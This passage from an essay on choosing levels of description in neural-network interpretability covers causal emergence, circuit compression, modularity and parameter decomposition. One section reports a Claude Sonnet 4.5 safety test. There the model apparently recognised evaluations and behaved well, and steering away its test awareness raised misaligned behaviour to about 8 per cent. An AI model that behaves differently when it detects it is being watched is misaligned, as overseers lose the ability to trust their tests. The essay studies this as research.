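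Laura Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016) identifies a gap in this account. Suppose the variable for the pigeon's target has only two possible values, scarlet and cyan. Every change in this variable changes whether she pecks, so "scarlet" now passes the test. It fails only if the alternatives include other shades of red. A researcher who compares just two sentences can make the same mistake with a network. A description of the exact words may seem proportional until she tries other words with the same meaning. Proportionality can therefore guide the choice of level only after she has stated a reasonable range of alternatives.

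### Causal emergence and its critics

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro*, tried to turn the choice of level into a calculation. They set a cause to each of its possible states equally often and measure how much the effect reveals about the setting:

effective information = *I*(*X*; *Y*), with every state of *X* equally likely,

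where *I* is the mutual information between cause *X* and effect *Y*, in bits. When a coarser description of the same system scores higher than a finer one, they call this causal emergence.

The carry out of bit 0 is a simple case. It is 1 only when both input bits are 1. If we set the four possible pairs of bits equally often, the carry is 1 a quarter of the time, and the effective information is

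−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits.

Now we group the pairs into "both 1" and "anything else", and set these two states equally often. The carry is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. By this measure, the coarser description is the better causal account.

But grouping the pairs also changed how often each one occurs, because 1 and 1 now comes up half the time instead of a quarter. With the new frequencies, the detailed description also scores 1 bit, so the whole gain came from the frequencies. In *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory* (2022), Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee make the related objection that Hoel's equal frequencies come from outside the system.

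They also object that interventions on grouped states can be ambiguous. In our example, "anything else" always gives a carry of 0, so the grouping works for the carry. But the sum bit is 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when only one input is 0, so setting the inputs to "anything else" does not determine the sum bit. Joe Dewhurst, in *Causal Emergence from Effective Information* (2021), accepts that a coarser description can be more informative, but argues that this concerns what we can learn from interventions and is not evidence of extra causes. Effective information can still help a researcher compare descriptions, provided she justifies the frequencies and checks that the grouped states have the same effects.

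### Why the finest description always passes

The most detailed description of a network always passes a test of fidelity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines an interpretation as a causal model that abstracts a circuit and gives nearly the same outputs, so every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself. Likewise, a copy of a network predicts the effect of every intervention without explaining anything. Neuroscience has also had this problem. He and colleagues note that a complete map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* did not by itself explain how they produce its behaviour.

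At the other extreme, a model with one variable, which turns the input directly into the output, is just as accurate about outputs. "It adds" is true of every adder, but has no carry for an engineer to force. Sun and Toneva measure where an interpretation lies between these extremes by how much the circuits that fit it can differ:

compression = largest distance between two circuits that implement the interpretation,

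where the distance compares the circuits' internal values. If only one circuit fits, as with the list of transistors, the compression is zero. It is highest for "it adds" and somewhere in between for the row of one-bit adders.

A correct explanation therefore has to meet a second requirement besides fidelity. One candidate is brevity. Among the descriptions that correctly predict a stated range of interventions, a researcher prefers the shortest. A common design for a one-bit adder has 28 transistors, so a transistor-level description has to cover 112 for a four-bit adder and 1,792 for a 64-bit adder. The description in modules needs only an eight-row table for the one-bit adder, the number of copies, and the rule that each copy passes its carry to the next. "It adds" is even shorter, but it can't predict the result of forcing a carry.

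Another candidate is reuse across tasks. Processors often use an adder to calculate memory addresses as well as sums. Someone who has described the adder correctly can predict how the addresses will go wrong if it breaks, but someone who calls it "the sum part" can't. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024), reports a case of reuse in GPT-2 medium. The circuit for indirect objects shared about 78 per cent of its attention heads with the circuit for naming the colour of an object. When the team adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the indirect-object circuit, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. This is better evidence than the overlap, because the team used an account of one task to work out how to improve another.

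The level of description also affects whether two networks count as working the same way. Sun and Toneva compare networks without first explaining either one. They alter components outside each network's circuit to produce copies that should have the same explanation. They check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own copies more than those of the other network. A score of 0 means they always do, and a score of 1 means this comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

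They tested the method on six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count the numbers, and the team made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. Two networks that sort in different ways may therefore share an explanation if "it sorts the list and checks the result" is detailed enough, but not if the explanation has to include the steps of the sort. The method is harder to apply to ordinary language models, because the researcher needs to know in advance which components lie outside the circuit.

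### Whether trained networks have modules

Engineers design adders with modules, but ordinary training does not require a network to have any. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for groups of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest. Trained networks usually divided into such groups more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. This is some evidence of structure, but strongly connected neurons do not necessarily work together on one operation.

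In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber looked for operations instead, by searching for the weights that a network needs for each function. In one experiment, a network had to add two pairs of numbers that arrived through separate inputs. It could have used one adder for both pairs, but it tended to use different weights for the two sums. Describing "the adder" in this network would therefore be misleading, even though the network adds correctly.

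Parameter decomposition is a newer way to search for modules. It splits a network's weights rather than its activations. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the trained weights *W* as a sum of components:

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ.

They look for components that add up to the original weights, are simple, and are mostly unnecessary on any one input. Suppose a layer doubles one number and triples another, and only one of the two is nonzero on each input. If we split the weights into a part that doubles and a part that triples, each input needs only one part. If we split every weight in half, the halves also add up to the original weights, but every input needs both. Leaving the weights whole is equivalent to the trivial interpretation. Every input then needs only one component, but that component is more complicated than necessary,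 so this option does worse on simplicity.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey (2025) changed the method so that it needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. They train small additional networks to predict how much each component matters for a given input. They then shrink the seemingly unimportant components by random amounts and penalise any change in the output. This makes it harder for a decomposition to succeed by relying on one convenient form of ablation.

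In small artificial networks, the method recovered mechanisms that the researchers already knew. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They recovered the expected two steps in a small network with an induction circuit, and found components in GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. These results make it more plausible that language models contain modules, but a few recognisable components do not show that the whole network divides neatly into parts.

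The settings also affect the components' size. A stronger penalty for complexity favours smaller components, and a stronger penalty for using several at once favours larger ones. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. As Lin and Liu report, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Leask and colleagues also found that features from larger autoencoders can be split further. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Someone who treats the features as the network's real units has to explain why one size of autoencoder is the right one.

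### Choosing a level by its use

Williams and colleagues think no single decomposition of a neural network is the true one. They criticise the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", which they attribute to Sharkey and colleagues. In biology, mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is one step in a larger process, and it depends on channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. Neither level is more real than the other, and which one matters depends on the question. Williams and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a particular setting.

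Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a related position in December 2025, when it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team argued that researchers should measure their progress on proxy tasks, which they can test today and which stand in for a longer-term goal. It would judge ambitious reverse-engineering in the same way, by its results on tasks and not by how closely it approximates a network's activations. This is an argument about how to judge research, and it does not claim that the right level of description depends on its use.

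The team's experience with sparse autoencoders gives some support to choosing units by their use, because different units were more useful for different jobs, even within the same kind of model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team stopped asking whether it was on the way to a complete, interpretable decomposition and started asking what autoencoders could do. Autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of. Simple probes and steering vectors (directions added to or subtracted from the activations) worked better for detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

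The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in 2025. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. To make the model less aware of being tested, Anthropic's researchers calculated a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers had improved the test without decomposing the model.

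But the 8 per cent has more than one possible explanation. The model may have been hiding behaviour that it would show outside a test, or the vector may have contained something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the behaviour. Google DeepMind's team raises the second possibility but considers it unlikely. Both explanations predict the same result for this intervention, but they have very different implications for whether the model is safe to release. Researchers can decide how much detail they need by considering what they will use the explanation for, but they can't determine which explanation is true that way.

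The team's own standard allows held-out tests of an explanation, because a proxy task can be a prediction about what an intervention will do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that if interpretability methods have to compete with simpler ones on a metric, the work that continues will be whatever improved the metric, whether or not it led to any understanding. This worry about incentives is reasonable, but it applies less to a metric based on difficult predictions about interventions than to one based on steering a model successfully.

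A network's response to an intervention does not depend on anyone's purpose, and those who hope for one true decomposition are right about that. Forcing the carry in a particular adder gives 13 or 9 regardless of what the engineer wants to know. Williams and colleagues can accept this and still deny that such facts single out one list of parts, since a description in terms of transistors and one in terms of one-bit adders both fit the facts. Their pluralism about levels gives no reason to accept conflicting accounts at the same level.

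A trained network may also have good modules for only part of what it does. Google DeepMind's team suspects that networks combine legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also contribute to performance. If so, researchers could find a short, accurate description of the legible part, but the rest might have no description much shorter than the weights.
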